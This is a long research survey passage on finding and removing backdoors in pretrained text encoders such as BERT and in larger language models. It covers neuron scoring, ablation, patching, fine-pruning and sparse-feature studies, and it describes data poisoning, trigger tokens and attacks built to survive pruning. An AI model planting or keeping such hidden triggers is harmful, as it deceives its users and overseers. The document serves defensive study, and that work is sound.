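
### Abnormal pre-activations

A pre-activation is a neuron's value before the activation function, which in BERT's feed-forward part is its entry in xW₁ + b₁. Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), assume that an ordinary neuron's pre-activations roughly follow one bell curve over all inputs. In a backdoor neuron, clean and triggered inputs form two separate curves:

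(1 − ρ)N(μ, σ²) + ρN(μ̂, σ̂²)

N(μ, σ²) is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the symbols with hats describe triggered inputs, and ρ is the share of triggered examples in the training data. Zheng and colleagues derive two scores from this assumption and state that the scores work only if it holds.

The first score is for a defender who has the poisoned training data. It rescales each neuron's pre-activations to mean 0 and variance 1 and computes their differential entropy:

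h = −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz

where p is the density of the rescaled values. A single bell curve has the highest entropy of any distribution with that variance, about 1.42, so a clearly lower value suggests a second curve. The score needs no labels and doesn't depend on batch normalisation or convolutional channels, but it does need triggered examples among the inputs. The attacker who poisons an encoder has no reason to publish them.

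The second score needs only unlabelled clean inputs and a network with batch normalisation. If the network trained on poisoned data, the stored averages describe the mixture of clean and triggered inputs. The defender measures each neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ on clean inputs and compares them with the stored values μ̃ and σ̃:

D = log(σ̃/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²)/(2σ̃²) − ½

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two bell curves, and it is zero when they match. Suppose a neuron has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean inputs, and a trigger present in 10% of the training data moves its mean to 4. The stored mean is then 0.4 and the stored variance 2.44, which gives D ≈ 0.18. A neuron that does not respond to the trigger would score about zero.

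This score cannot work for BERT because BERT's layer normalisation computes a new mean and variance from the entries of each vector and stores neither. The encoder therefore has no stored statistics from the attacker's data to compare with those of clean text. The bell-curve assumption is also doubtful for feed-forward neurons, since the activations of a neuron that responds to a pattern found in one text out of ten may have two peaks even on clean data.

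### Weight size and the channel Lipschitz constant

The remaining scores look for unusually large weights. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) reason that a channel must be very sensitive if a small trigger is to change it greatly, so backdoor channels should have high constants. The exact constant is hard to compute, but for channel k of layer l it cannot exceed

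‖wₖ‖ × ‖W⁽¹⁾‖ × … × ‖W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾‖

Here wₖ is the channel's row of weights, and the norm of each earlier layer's matrix W is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. All channels in one layer share the factors from earlier layers, so ranking them requires only their own weights. The method deletes every channel whose value is more than u standard deviations above its layer's mean.

The score needs no data. Zheng and colleagues fold any batch normalisation into the weights and give the formula for both linear and convolutional layers. In BERT, the score would be the Euclidean length of a neuron's vector of 768 incoming weights. Neurons within a block can be compared directly, but comparing neurons from different blocks would require a bound that also covers attention and layer normalisation.

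In a ResNet-18 with a backdoor trained in through poisoned CIFAR-10 images, channels that changed most when the trigger appeared usually had high bounds. But the bound describes the worst possible input change, and a trigger produces a particular one. If the input to a neuron changes by a vector Δ, its pre-activation changes by

w·Δ = ‖w‖ × ‖Δ‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. In 768 dimensions the cosine between random directions is typically about 0.04 in size. A neuron with weights of length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 therefore responds about six times as strongly as one with weights of length 2 and a cosine of 0.04. A backdoor neuron only needs to point in the right direction, and its weights can be of ordinary size. *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* makes a related objection, that the method ignores data although data play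 a crucial role in revealing a backdoor.

Li and colleagues instead compare a filter's weights with its usefulness. They measure usefulness by the clean loss change, which is the loss on labelled clean images without the filter minus the loss with it. Their assumption is that the network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so that large weights survive only if they serve some purpose. A filter with large weights and little effect on clean images may then be serving the backdoor. The core of their method learns a mask mᵢ between 0 and 1 for each filter by minimising

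L + λ Σ ‖wᵢ‖mᵢ

where L is the clean classification loss of the masked network and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term pushes down the masks of filters with large weights, while the first protects those that the clean task needs.

The method does not depend on batch normalisation, and it treats a fully connected layer as a 1 × 1 convolution, so the formula would fit a feed-forward neuron. However, like Adversarial Neuron Pruning, it needs labels to compute L. The assumption about weight size also does not always hold. Li and colleagues found that two advanced attacks, DFST and LIRA, can leave backdoor filters with small weights that are hard to tell from redundant filters, and they added an unlearning step to expose these backdoor filters.

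### What a platform can use

| Score | Inputs it needs | Labels | Batch normalisation | Convolutional channels | Use on BERT with auxiliary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low average activation | Clean | No | No | No | Yes |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Clean | Yes | No | No | Only with a substitute loss |
| Pre-activation entropy | Clean and triggered | No | No | No | No, triggered text is missing |
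| Difference from stored averages | Clean | No | Yes | No | No |
| Channel Lipschitz bound | None | No | No | No | Yes, within each block |
| Weight size against clean loss change | Clean | Yes | No | No | Only with a substitute loss |

Labels are a bigger obstacle than architecture. Dunnett and colleagues' method learns one mask to remove the backdoor and an inverse mask to preserve it. Several of its losses compare the predictions of differently masked networks with one another rather than with the true labels, but even these losses need a classifier, because an encoder on its own makes no class predictions.

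Low average activation and the Lipschitz bound are the only criteria a platform can use without modifying them. They can easily rank neurons differently, since a neuron with large incoming weights may have low or high activation on clean text.

### Testing the weight score on pretrained encoders

In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the Lipschitz score on image encoders with backdoors. They chose it because it was the only removal method they found that needs no clean data. They assume the defender is a user with limited computing power who downloads an encoder, leaves it mostly unchanged and trains a three-layer classifier on top.

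The encoders were ResNet-18 networks pretrained without labels on one of two photo datasets, CIFAR-10 or STL-10. The two attacks, BadEncoder and DRUPE, fine-tune a clean encoder so that triggered images end up in a class the attacker has chosen, which POR and NeuBA do not allow. Without repair, the ASR ranged from 80.49% to 99.63% across twelve combinations of attack, pretraining data and later task.

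Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tried every cutoff u from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. They applied the method only to the part of the model that contained the backdoor, an advantage a real defender lacks. They pruned the encoder when it was poisoned, the classifier when the user's training images were poisoned, and both when the same trigger was in both. No value of u gave both low ASR and high accuracy in any of these cases. As u decreased and the method removed more channels, accuracy and ASR fell almost together.

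They then compared the bound for each channel in the last four convolutional layers with the channel's actual change when the trigger appeared. The two were positively correlated in a classifier trained from scratch on poisoned images, which agrees with the original result. They found no clear relationship in an encoder poisoned with DRUPE. But the two networks differed in both the attack and the training method, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the different results.

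The paper concludes that assumptions about which neurons carry a backdoor are unreliable when based on the model alone. The experiment supports this for the Lipschitz score, but it did not test scores based on low average activation, sensitivity to changed weights or pre-activation distributions. Those scores may do better or worse on the same encoders.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also suggest that the backdoor in a pretrained encoder relies on "more dispersed" channels. A weak correlation with weight size is not evidence of this, because ten channels with ordinary weights could carry the whole backdoor and the Lipschitz score would still miss them.

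### Looking for clean channels instead

They instead identify the channels that the user's task needs and distrust the rest. The defender starts with a classifier trained on the encoder and a set of labelled images known to be clean. The defender first damages the model deliberately by changing only the parameters of its normalisation layers until training accuracy drops below 20%, then freezes the weights and learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for each channel to restore accuracy on the clean images. Channels that help restore accuracy get high values. The defender then returns to the original encoder, keeps the 90% of channels in each layer with the highest values, and either deletes the remaining 10% or resets them to random values and retrains them.

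Zhang, Zhou and colleagues assume that clean channels are easier to recognise than backdoor channels, arguing that clean behaviour varies less than backdoors do. A channel like C in the invented example could still be a problem, because it helps with clean inputs and so might receive a high mask value.

In tests on poisoned encoders they used a clean 20% of each later task's dataset. The figures below are averages over the twelve combinations:

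| Treatment of the encoder | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.4 | 95.2 |
| Least trusted 10% of channels deleted | 62.4 | 2.6 |
| Least trusted 10% reset and retrained | 83.8 | 1.9 |

Both versions nearly eliminated the backdoor, keeping ASR at or below 5.23% in every combination. Deletion alone lowered accuracy by eight percentage points. Accuracy was higher after retraining, but the comparison is uneven because the model without repair had a frozen encoder, while the repaired model could adapt a tenth of its channels to the task.

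Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared the filter with methods that train a new encoder to imitate the old one. Those methods generally left a higher attack success rate (ASR). Deleting a random 10% of channels would have been a more informative comparison. Without that test, the filter's low ASR could mean that it found the backdoor channels, or that these backdoors fail when almost any 10% of channels are deleted.

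The method also works on transformers with some changes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues treat each output of a linear layer as a channel, so a layer with 1,536 outputs has 1,536 masks, and they use layer normalisation for the initial damage. In the first matrix of a feed-forward block, each such channel is a feed-forward neuron. On a vision transformer, their full defence, which includes the filter and retraining, reduced the ASR from 98.79% to 0.26% for BadEncoder and from 99.83% to 4.50% for DRUPE. Accuracy fell by 3.9 and 1.3 percentage points, respectively.

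They did not study language models. A user with labelled task data could try the same procedure on BERT, but a platform without such data could not, because both the damage and the recovery depend on labels. The resulting mask is also specific to one task, and a platform has to serve many.

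## Testing whether the neurons carry the backdoor, and how concentrated it is

Recording activations and ranking neurons only identifies candidates. To test whether these neurons carry the backdoor, an experimenter changes their activations, individually or in groups, and measures the effect on the output.

### Responding, being needed and being enough

A neuron responds to the trigger if its activation changes when the trigger appears. The backdoor depends on the neuron if removing the neuron weakens the attack. The neuron is sufficient if setting it to its triggered activation produces the attack in text without the trigger. Recording activations can show that a neuron responds, but not that the backdoor depends on it or that it is sufficient.

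Many neurons probably respond to the trigger without being needed for the backdoor. Those in later blocks may switch on or off only because an early block has changed the vector at [CLS]. Deleting them would leave the cause of the backdoor in place.

A backdoor can also survive the deletion of a neuron that is sufficient to produce it. If two neurons can each change the classifier's answer on their own, deleting only one leaves the backdoor working. Deleting neurons one at a time would therefore miss both, so it is important to test groups as well. If the attack instead needs both neurons, deleting either one stops it, even though neither could produce it alone.

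### Zero ablation, mean ablation and patching

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero for every text, which has the same effect as deleting the neuron. It is therefore the most direct test of pruning, but it also changes how the encoder processes clean text. For example, if a neuron's activation averages 0.60 on clean text and 2.80 on triggered text, zero ablation reduces both averages to zero. If the attack then fails, part of the reason may be that later blocks have lost an input they rely on for all text, clean or triggered.

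Mean ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its average on clean text. In the same example, this removes only the 2.20 that the trigger added to the activation on triggered text. On clean text, it leaves the average activation unchanged but removes the variation between texts. A defender could also use mean ablation as a permanent repair. Because the neuron now contributes a constant, the defender can delete it and add its average clean activation, multiplied by its outgoing vector, to the block's bias b₂.

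Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, applied it to Gaperon, a family of English and French text generators whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French or German. The measure was

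Δ = log p(y | x̃, a(x̃) ← a(x)) − log p(y | x̃)

Here x is a text with the real trigger, x̃ is the same text with a fake one, a is the activation of one component, and y is the first token of the foreign-language continuation. The arrow means that the activation from x replaces the one from x̃. A large Δ shows that this component alone can produce part of the trigger's effect in a text without the real trigger. Lasnier and colleagues made ten fake triggers for each language, each with as many tokens as the real one, so that the positions in the two texts lined up.

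An encoder with a target vector v allows a measure that requires no classifier. Let s be the cosine similarity between the final [CLS] vector and v. Copying clean activations into triggered text tests whether the backdoor needs a group of neurons, and copying triggered activations into clean text tests whether the group suffices:

need = (s_triggered − s_patched) ÷ (s_triggered − s_clean)

sufficiency = (s_patched − s_clean) ÷ (s_triggered − s_clean)

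Suppose s is 0.05 on clean text and 0.98 on triggered text. If giving the neurons their clean activations lowers s on the triggered text to 0.20, the need is 0.78 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 0.84. If giving them their triggered activations raises s on the clean text only to 0.35, the sufficiency is 0.30 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 0.32. The backdoor would then depend heavily on these neurons but also on something else, such as attention. BadPre has no target vector, so the experimenter would have to measure the distance from the clean output instead of s.

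### Defining concentration

A backdoor's concentration is the smallest share of neurons whose removal brings the attack success rate (ASR) down to the clean error level:

concentration = size of the smallest such set ÷ 36,864

A lower figure means a more concentrated backdoor. The ASR is the maximum over all the attacker's triggers, and the clean error level is the maximum ASR that the same triggers produce with a clean encoder fine-tuned on the same task. Destroying the encoder does not pass this test, because a classifier that gives every text the same label has an ASR of 100% for that label.

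Nobody can search every subset of 36,864 neurons, so the experimenter ranks the neurons and removes them from the top down, measuring the ASR as they go. This gives an upper bound on the concentration. If removing the top 200 is enough, the concentration is at most 0.54%, but with a better ranking, removing 20 might be enough. If removing the top 5,000 is not enough, the backdoor may be dispersed or the ranking may be poor.

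The experimenter should also remove the same number of neurons at random, taking as many from each block as the ranking did, and repeat this for several draws. If removing 200 random neurons also stops the attack, the backdoor is fragile, and the test doesn't show that the ranking found the neurons that carry it. This comparison is especially important when the encoder is fine-tuned after pruning, because fine-tuning may further weaken a damaged backdoor regardless of which neurons were removed.

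The ASR alone can hide gradual progress because it counts changed labels. Suppose the trigger raises the score of the attacker's label by 10 units, spread equally over 1,000 neurons, and a clean text favours the correct label by 4. Deleting one of these neurons lowers the trigger's effect by 0.01, so the ASR is still 100% after 500 deletions, when the effect is 5. It collapses only after 600 deletions, or 1.6% of the encoder's neurons. Random deletion would have to remove about 60% of the encoder's neurons to get the same result. The similarity s or the score itself would show the small steps, so one of them is worth recording alongside the ASR.

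### What the trigger-only counts show

Zhu and colleagues counted the trigger-only neurons in two backdoored BERT encoders, before and after their own repair:

| Attack | Task | Before repair | Share of 36,864 | After repair | Share of 36,864 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR | SST-2 | 1,455 | 3.9% | 749 | 2.0% |
| POR | HSOL | 1,209 | 3.3% | 585 | 1.6% |
| POR | AG News | 1,522 | 4.1% | 241 | 0.7% |
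| NeuBA | SST-2 | 2,065 | 5.6% | 1,535 | 4.2% |
| NeuBA | HSOL | 1,555 | 4.2% | 486 | 1.3% |
| NeuBA | AG News | 1,633 | 4.4% | 670 | 1.8% |

About 4% of the encoder's neurons respond to the trigger. Zhu and colleagues did not remove these neurons to see whether the attack would fail, so we can't conclude that the backdoor occupies about 4% of the encoder.

The table also lacks a count of trigger-only neurons for a clean encoder. This count equals the number of neurons active on triggered text multiplied by one minus the overlap ratio. If 10,000 neurons are active and the ratio is 0.92, 800 are trigger-only, even without a backdoor. The high overlap that Zhu and colleagues found in clean BERT suggests that the backdoor accounts for part of each count in the table, but the size of that part is unknown.

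The counts after repair are stronger evidence that the number of trigger-only neurons doesn't measure how concentrated the backdoor is. On SST-2, the repair lowered NeuBA's maximum ASR from 100% to 12.28%. Even a clean model with the repaired classifier's accuracy of 90.12% would have an ASR of about 10% or more, so the attack had almost gone. Yet the encoder still had 1,535 trigger-only neurons, about three quarters of the original number. The POR encoder had fewer before repair (1,455), when its maximum ASR on SST-2 was 100%.

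There are two likely explanations. Many of the trigger-only neurons may never have mattered to the attack. Or they may have mattered only when strongly active, and a neuron whose activation falls from 3.0 to 0.1 still counts as active when the threshold is zero. Zhu and colleagues don't say whether the neurons they counted after repair were the same ones they counted before.

The true concentration could be above or below 4%. Ten of the 1,455 neurons might carry the whole POR backdoor, while the rest only react to it. A defender might also have to remove more than 1,455 neurons, because a trigger-only count leaves out neurons that are also active on clean text.

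### Resetting the top of BERT

A cruder way to locate the backdoor is to replace part of the encoder with random weights. Zhang and colleagues reset the last transformer block, the pooler, or both in the NeuBA encoder, then used it for three tasks: SST-2, the spam task Enron, and OLID, a set of posts for detecting offensive language. The pooler is a small layer that BERT places between the last block and the classifier. It multiplies the [CLS] vector by a 768 × 768 matrix, adds a bias, and maps each number into the range from −1 to 1.

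Resetting the pooler alone worked best:

| Task and label attacked | ASR without defence (%) | ASR with pooler reset (%) | ASR of Softmax Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, positive | 100.0 | 58.0 | 13.0 |
| SST-2, negative | 93.0 | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| OLID, offensive | 99.9 | 26.6 | 8.5 |
| OLID, not offensive | 91.9 | 75.9 | 30.4 |
| Enron, spam | 99.2 | 26.7 | 1.8 |
| Enron, not spam | 92.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

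The last column roughly shows the clean error level, because Softmax Attack, a rival method, plants no backdoor and hardly worked on BERT. It only searches for inputs that might fool the classifier. Resetting the pooler almost eliminated the backdoor for two of the six labels but left it far above the clean level for the other four. Clean performance barely changed. Accuracy on SST-2 stayed at 93.2%, and the F1 score on OLID, which combines precision and recall, fell from 80.7 to 80.2.

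The experiment shows that the backdoor relied partly on the pooler, a layer that neuron pruning, in the usual sense, doesn't touch. The pooler has about 590,000 parameters but none of BERT's 36,864 feed-forward neurons. Resetting it helped more than resetting the last block, which contains 3,072 of those neurons. This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one Zhang and colleagues draw, as they infer that BERT stores this backdoor mainly in its top layers.

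After the reset, the [CLS] vector that reached the pooler probably still contained information about the triggered text, and the original pooler had helped to suppress it. A pooler can make moderately different vectors nearly identical by squeezing large values towards −1 or 1. If the last block had produced the same [CLS] vector for every triggered text, any pooler would have turned it into a constant, the classifier would have returned a constant label, and the ASR for that label would have stayed near 100%, but it didn't on any of the three tasks.

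The backdoor's location also depends on the architecture. When Zhang and colleagues reset the last layer of VGGNet, a convolutional image network, the ASR stayed at 97.8% or above on all three image tasks.

### Removing whole layers from small text generators

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) tested whole feed-forward and attention modules in decoders, which are transformers that generate text one token at a time. They planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on data in which 3% of the examples were poisoned.

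Lamparth and Reuel trained toy models with three layers and 338,000 parameters on artificial sequences in which positive words follow positive words and negative words follow negative ones. In the poisoned sequences, a positive trigger word switched the sentiment to negative. They measured the share of the ten most likely next words that were negative. After a positive word and the trigger, this share was 0.35 in a model with two sentiments and 0.23 in one that also had neutral words.

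Mean ablation of any one of the three feed-forward parts lowered both figures to zero. Ablating the second layer's attention raised them to 0.44 and 0.63, while ablating the first layer's attention broke the model's language altogether. The backdoor in these models therefore depended on all three feed-forward parts.

But a backdoor can depend on a component that doesn't itself push towards the attack. Lamparth and Reuel also used the logit lens, which translates each component's output directly into predictions of the next word. In the model with three sentiments, the first and third feed-forward parts favoured negative words after the trigger. The second favoured only positive ones, yet the backdoor failed without it. Presumably it passes on or prepares something that the third part uses.

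Patching was inconclusive for Lamparth and Reuel. When they copied activations from a pair of positive words into the run with the trigger, the model lost almost all its negative predictions. They suspect that the foreign activations disrupted the model too much to identify any particular module from the result. The same could happen in an encoder, where a patched block may receive a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use.

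The sufficiency test replaced a feed-forward part with a simple matrix that keeps only one or two directions of that part's output. This reproduced the original response to the trigger almost exactly. The result is weaker evidence than it looks because the matrix's strength was tuned to match that response. Still, one or two directions carried a large part of what the layer contributed to the backdoor.

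The results were less clear-cut in GPT-2 Medium, a decoder with 24 layers and 355 million parameters. The trigger was a three-word phrase, and the ASR was the average probability of toxicity that a separate classifier assigned to the continuations. Before ablation, it was 0.29. Ablating the feed-forward part of layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered it to between 0.13 and 0.19. Ablating the same part of layer 5 made no difference, and ablating it in any layer after 8 had no significant effect. Ablating layers 2 and 3 together gave 0.12, barely lower than the 0.13 for layer 3 alone.

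Each of those feed-forward parts holds one twenty-fourth of the model's feed-forward neurons, so the test removed about 8% of them, and about 40% of the attack remained. This shows that early layers can matter more than late ones, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues inferred for BERT. It doesn't show how concentrated the backdoor is, because whole layers are a poor approximation to the smallest set of neurons that carries it. A few neurons scattered over six layers could have carried all of it.

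Lamparth and Reuel also froze parts of GPT-2 Medium while planting the backdoor, so that training couldn't change them. Freezing the feed-forward part of layer 22 lowered the final ASR to 0.12, even though ablating late layers in the finished model had no significant effect. Freezing measures how well training can build a backdoor with some parts fixed, so it doesn't locate a backdoor that already exists.

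### The trigger's own input vector

Before the first block, BERT looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Backdoor Token Unlearning* that much of a backdoor depends on the vectors of the trigger tokens. They poisoned 10% of the SST-2 training data and found that the vectors of trigger words moved about 0.1 further than those of clean words when they trained only BERT's lookup table, but only about 0.01 further when they trained the whole network.

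Their defence uses this difference. It trains the lookup table on the suspect data, picks out the tokens whose vectors moved most, and overwrites the entries that changed most with those of the padding token, which BERT uses to fill up short texts. It then fine-tunes the model on a little clean data. The ASR fell below 10% on SST-2, OLID and AG News when the triggers were rare words or fixed sentences.

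The backdoor needs the trigger's input vector almost by definition, because a network cannot react to a token that it can no longer tell apart from padding. Overwriting the vector would stop the attack whether ten neurons or ten thousand carried it from there, so success with this method is not evidence that the backdoor is concentrated in neurons. The vector moves less when the whole network is trained, which suggests, if anything, that the other layers carry much of the backdoor when they can change too.

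The method is also harder to use on a published encoder. Jiang and colleagues assume a defender who has the poisoned, labelled data and can track how the vectors change during training, but a platform that receives a POR or NeuBA encoder has only the final vectors. And if the trigger is a common word such as "the", overwriting its vector would degrade the encoder's output for every text that contains it.

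### Critical neurons and sparse features in larger decoders

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much removing feed-forward units helps. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that changing an average of 0.1% of neurons cuts the ASR by more than 95% in relative terms. In BERT-base, 0.1% would be 37 neurons.

DeCNIP deals with backdoors that make a chat model obey harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. It first uses a gradient-based search to recover substitute triggers. It then averages activations over harmful requests with a recovered trigger, and compares them with a baseline from harmless requests and harmful ones without a trigger. In each layer, it selects neurons whose activation is positive in both cases but exceeds the baseline by more than a set amount and a set proportion. In matrices with no activation function directly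 after them, it also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by a large enough margin. It multiplies the corresponding weights by a small damping factor, though a factor of zero would delete the neurons entirely.

The defence reduced the mean ASR over five models and four attacks from 65.18% to 2.90% with the recovered triggers and 2.52% with the original ones. The reduction varied by model. ASR fell from 64.55% to 0.01% on Qwen3-8B, and from 82.36% to 9.39% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a relative reduction of 89%.

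This is good evidence that the attacks depend on the selected neurons as a group. It is less clear that they depend on these neurons in particular, since the main text compares DeCNIP with seven other defences but not with damping an equal number of random neurons. Even that control might be too weak, because the selection rule favours neurons with large activations, and damping any 0.1% of such neurons could disrupt a model's behaviour. A fairer test would damp neurons that are just as active but don't respond to the trigger.

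Setting the damping factor close to zero sharply lowered scores for coding, conversation and following instructions, which also suggests that the selected neurons do more than carry the backdoor. The paper reports that the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance at the chosen setting, but it gives that setting as 0.01 in its list of settings and as 0.1, the default, in its discussion of the factor. Pruning would delete the same neurons entirely, which might reduce performance much more.

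Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied the Gaperon models and looked at combinations of neurons instead. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + Σ hⱼdⱼ

Each direction dⱼ is a feature, b is a constant vector and hⱼ is the feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. Antoun and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs and the residual stream, which is the running total that every part of every block adds its output to. They tested whether each feature distinguished triggered text from ordinary translation requests and samples of pretraining text. They then ablated features by setting hⱼ to zero, and steered the model by adding a multiple of dⱼ to its activations on text without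 the trigger.

In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features from the residual stream, the attention outputs and the feed-forward outputs all detected the trigger almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 1.0, but their effects on the model were very different. Steering with residual features made up to 89% of ordinary English prompts continue in French, compared with 2% for attention or feed-forward features. Ablating residual features lowered the rate of triggered German by up to 92 percentage points, compared with at most 4 points for feed-forward features. These are the best figures from many training runs, so an unlucky choice of settings can't explain why the feed-forward features had so little effect, although limitations of the autoencoder might.

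The German results also show that features can be necessary for the switch without being sufficient to cause it. Ablating the right residual features stopped the switch to German, but steering with them never caused it in these runs. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of German in the pretraining data, less than 1%. Conversely, a feature that can produce French isn't necessarily one the backdoor uses. An autoencoder trained without any triggered text still contained a feature that turned 91% of ordinary prompts into French.

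A result from layer 31 resembles the problem with trigger-only counts. The best feature for the French trigger in that layer mostly promoted common French words, and ablating the selected features raised the rate of French from 71% to 77%. These features reflected an output language that earlier layers had already determined.

The two studies are compatible because DeCNIP weakens neurons in every layer at once, whereas Antoun and colleagues ablated features in the output of a single feed-forward part. If ten layers each supply a tenth of the signal, removing one layer's share changes little, but weakening a few neurons in each of the ten could stop the attack. The residual stream sums the contributions of all earlier layers, which would explain why ablation worked best there.

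A backdoor can follow a single direction in the residual stream while thousands of neurons write to that direction. It would then look highly dispersed to anyone who can only prune neurons, even though removing directions would show it to be highly concentrated.

The behaviours also differ. A chat model normally refuses harmful requests, so almost any disturbance that stops it from complying counts as a success for the defence. The Gaperon models have no such default, and Antoun and colleagues counted an ablation only if the model still switched language at least half the time after the autoencoder rewrote its activations.

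### How encoders with target vectors differ

The decoder backdoors use abilities that the model already has. Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten attention heads (separate units within the attention part) that responded most to a trigger with the ten most involved in ordinary French or German. Three to six heads were in both groups, far more than expected by chance. The researchers warn that removing shared components could damage general abilities. Ablating the shared heads made predictions of German text much worse than ablating random heads did, but it hardly affected French in the two larger models.

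A target vector doesn't correspond to anything the encoder could already do. It may be an arbitrary pattern of +1 and −1, far from the output for any real text, so the attacker has to train the encoder to map the trigger to it. This new mapping might share fewer neurons with ordinary processing, which would make pruning easier, but the decoder studies cannot confirm this.

In principle, one neuron could be enough for the last step. BERT adds the output of a block's feed-forward layer to that layer's input, then normalises the sum to a standard length. Suppose a neuron in the last block adds a vector in the target direction that is perpendicular to the rest of the sum and ten times as long. The cosine between the total and the target is then 10 ÷ √101 ≈ 0.995, and after normalisation the text's own contribution is only about a tenth of the total length. The neuron would need an exceptionally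 large activation or large outgoing weights, so it would be fairly easy to spot. Many neurons with ordinary weights could produce the same sum without standing out.

The signal also has more possible routes in BERT. In a decoder, a token can attend only to earlier ones, and Antoun and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of Gaperon-8B in which the French trigger's signal passes through a bottleneck at the trigger's last token. In BERT, every position can attend to the trigger in every block. The signal could therefore reach [CLS] by several paths, and removing the neurons on one path might not disable the backdoor.

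NeuBA also has six triggers, which may or may not share neurons. If each relied on a separate group of 40, a defender who found and pruned one group would lower the ASR for one trigger but leave the maximum across triggers at 100%. Removing all six groups would take 240 neurons, or 0.65% of the encoder. If the triggers shared most of their neurons, pruning one group would largely disable all six.

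None of these experiments measures how concentrated a POR, NeuBA or BadPre backdoor is in BERT's feed-forward neurons. To measure this, an experimenter would need to know the trigger, rank the neurons by paired difference and outgoing weight, and remove perhaps the top 37, 369 and 1,843 (0.1%, 1% and 5%), along with random sets of the same size for comparison. The experimenter would have to fine-tune each pruned encoder with several random seeds, because the seed affects both which label a target vector produces and how far the [CLS] vector must move before the label flips.

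## Pruning feed-forward neurons and fine-tuning what remains

Ranking neurons by their average activation on clean text suits a platform best, because it needs neither a trigger nor labels. Fine-pruning deletes the neurons with the lowest averages and fine-tunes the rest. The method was first used on image and speech networks. Two teams later tried versions of it on BERT with the NeuBA backdoor. One almost eliminated the attack on film reviews, but after the other team's pruning, a trigger still worked about two-thirds of the time.

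### The original method for convolutional networks

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, consider a user who pays an outside company to train a network and receives one with a backdoor. The user runs the network on a clean, labelled validation set that the attacker has never seen, records each neuron's average activation, and deletes neurons in order, starting with the lowest average. After each deletion, the user measures accuracy on the validation set, stopping when it falls below a preset threshold. The user then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

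A "neuron" here is an output channel of the last convolutional layer. Liu and colleagues pruned only that layer because they expected deletions in later layers to affect the network's behaviour more. They tested three networks with backdoors:

- A face recogniser identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker had chosen.
- A speech recogniser reported each spoken digit as the next one up when a certain noise was present.
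- A traffic-sign detector misread signs with a Post-it note on them.

Pruning went through roughly three phases. It first removed neurons that were active on neither clean nor triggered inputs, so nothing changed. It then removed neurons that only the trigger activated, and the attack failed while accuracy held. After that, it removed neurons needed for clean inputs, and accuracy began to fall.

The attacks collapsed once between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, when accuracy was still close to its original level. A user without the trigger cannot observe this collapse and sees only the accuracy. In these networks that was enough, because a user who stopped after a 4% loss of accuracy had already passed the point of collapse:

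| Network | ASR without repair (%) | Pruning alone (%) | Fine-tuning alone (%) | Fine-pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spoken digits | 77.0 | 13 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Traffic signs | 99.1 | 35 | 92.1 | 28.8 |

The traffic-sign attack counts any misreading as a success, and this makes a low figure harder to reach.

Fine-tuning alone barely helped with traffic signs. Liu and colleagues explain that a ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every clean input receives no gradient, so fine-tuning on clean data leaves its weights as the attacker set them. Pruning removes these neurons.

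Pruning can remove a backdoor that has its own neurons, but an attacker who expects pruning can train the network so that the backdoor and the clean task share neurons. Liu and colleagues also built such networks, and pruning alone failed on them. In the face recogniser, the attack weakened only after accuracy had dropped below 23%. Fine-tuning can change the shared neurons because they are active on clean data. On these networks, fine-pruning reduced the ASR to 0% for faces and digits and 36.6% for traffic signs.

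This reasoning is weaker for a pretrained encoder. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every parameter of BERT and still leaves NeuBA and POR with success rates near 100%, so a backdoor in shared neurons could survive the fine-tuning step. The gradient argument is also only approximate under GELU, whose slope is about −0.085 at an input of −2 and −0.0005 at −4, so a quiet neuron in BERT still receives some gradient from clean text. Liu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks with ReLU, and they caution that the defence may not carry over to other designs.

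### The version for transformers

Zhu and colleagues adapted the method to BERT's feed-forward neurons. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the auxiliary text through the encoder and record every feed-forward neuron's activation at [CLS], after GELU.
2. Average each neuron's activation over all the texts and sort the neurons from lowest to highest.
3. Take the chosen number of neurons from the bottom. For each neuron j, set column j of W₁ and entry j of b₁ to zero.
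4. Attach a classifier and fine-tune the encoder on the task.

Step 3 removes the neuron because its input is now x·0 + 0 = 0 for every text, and

GELU(0) = 0 × Φ(0) = 0 × 0.5 = 0

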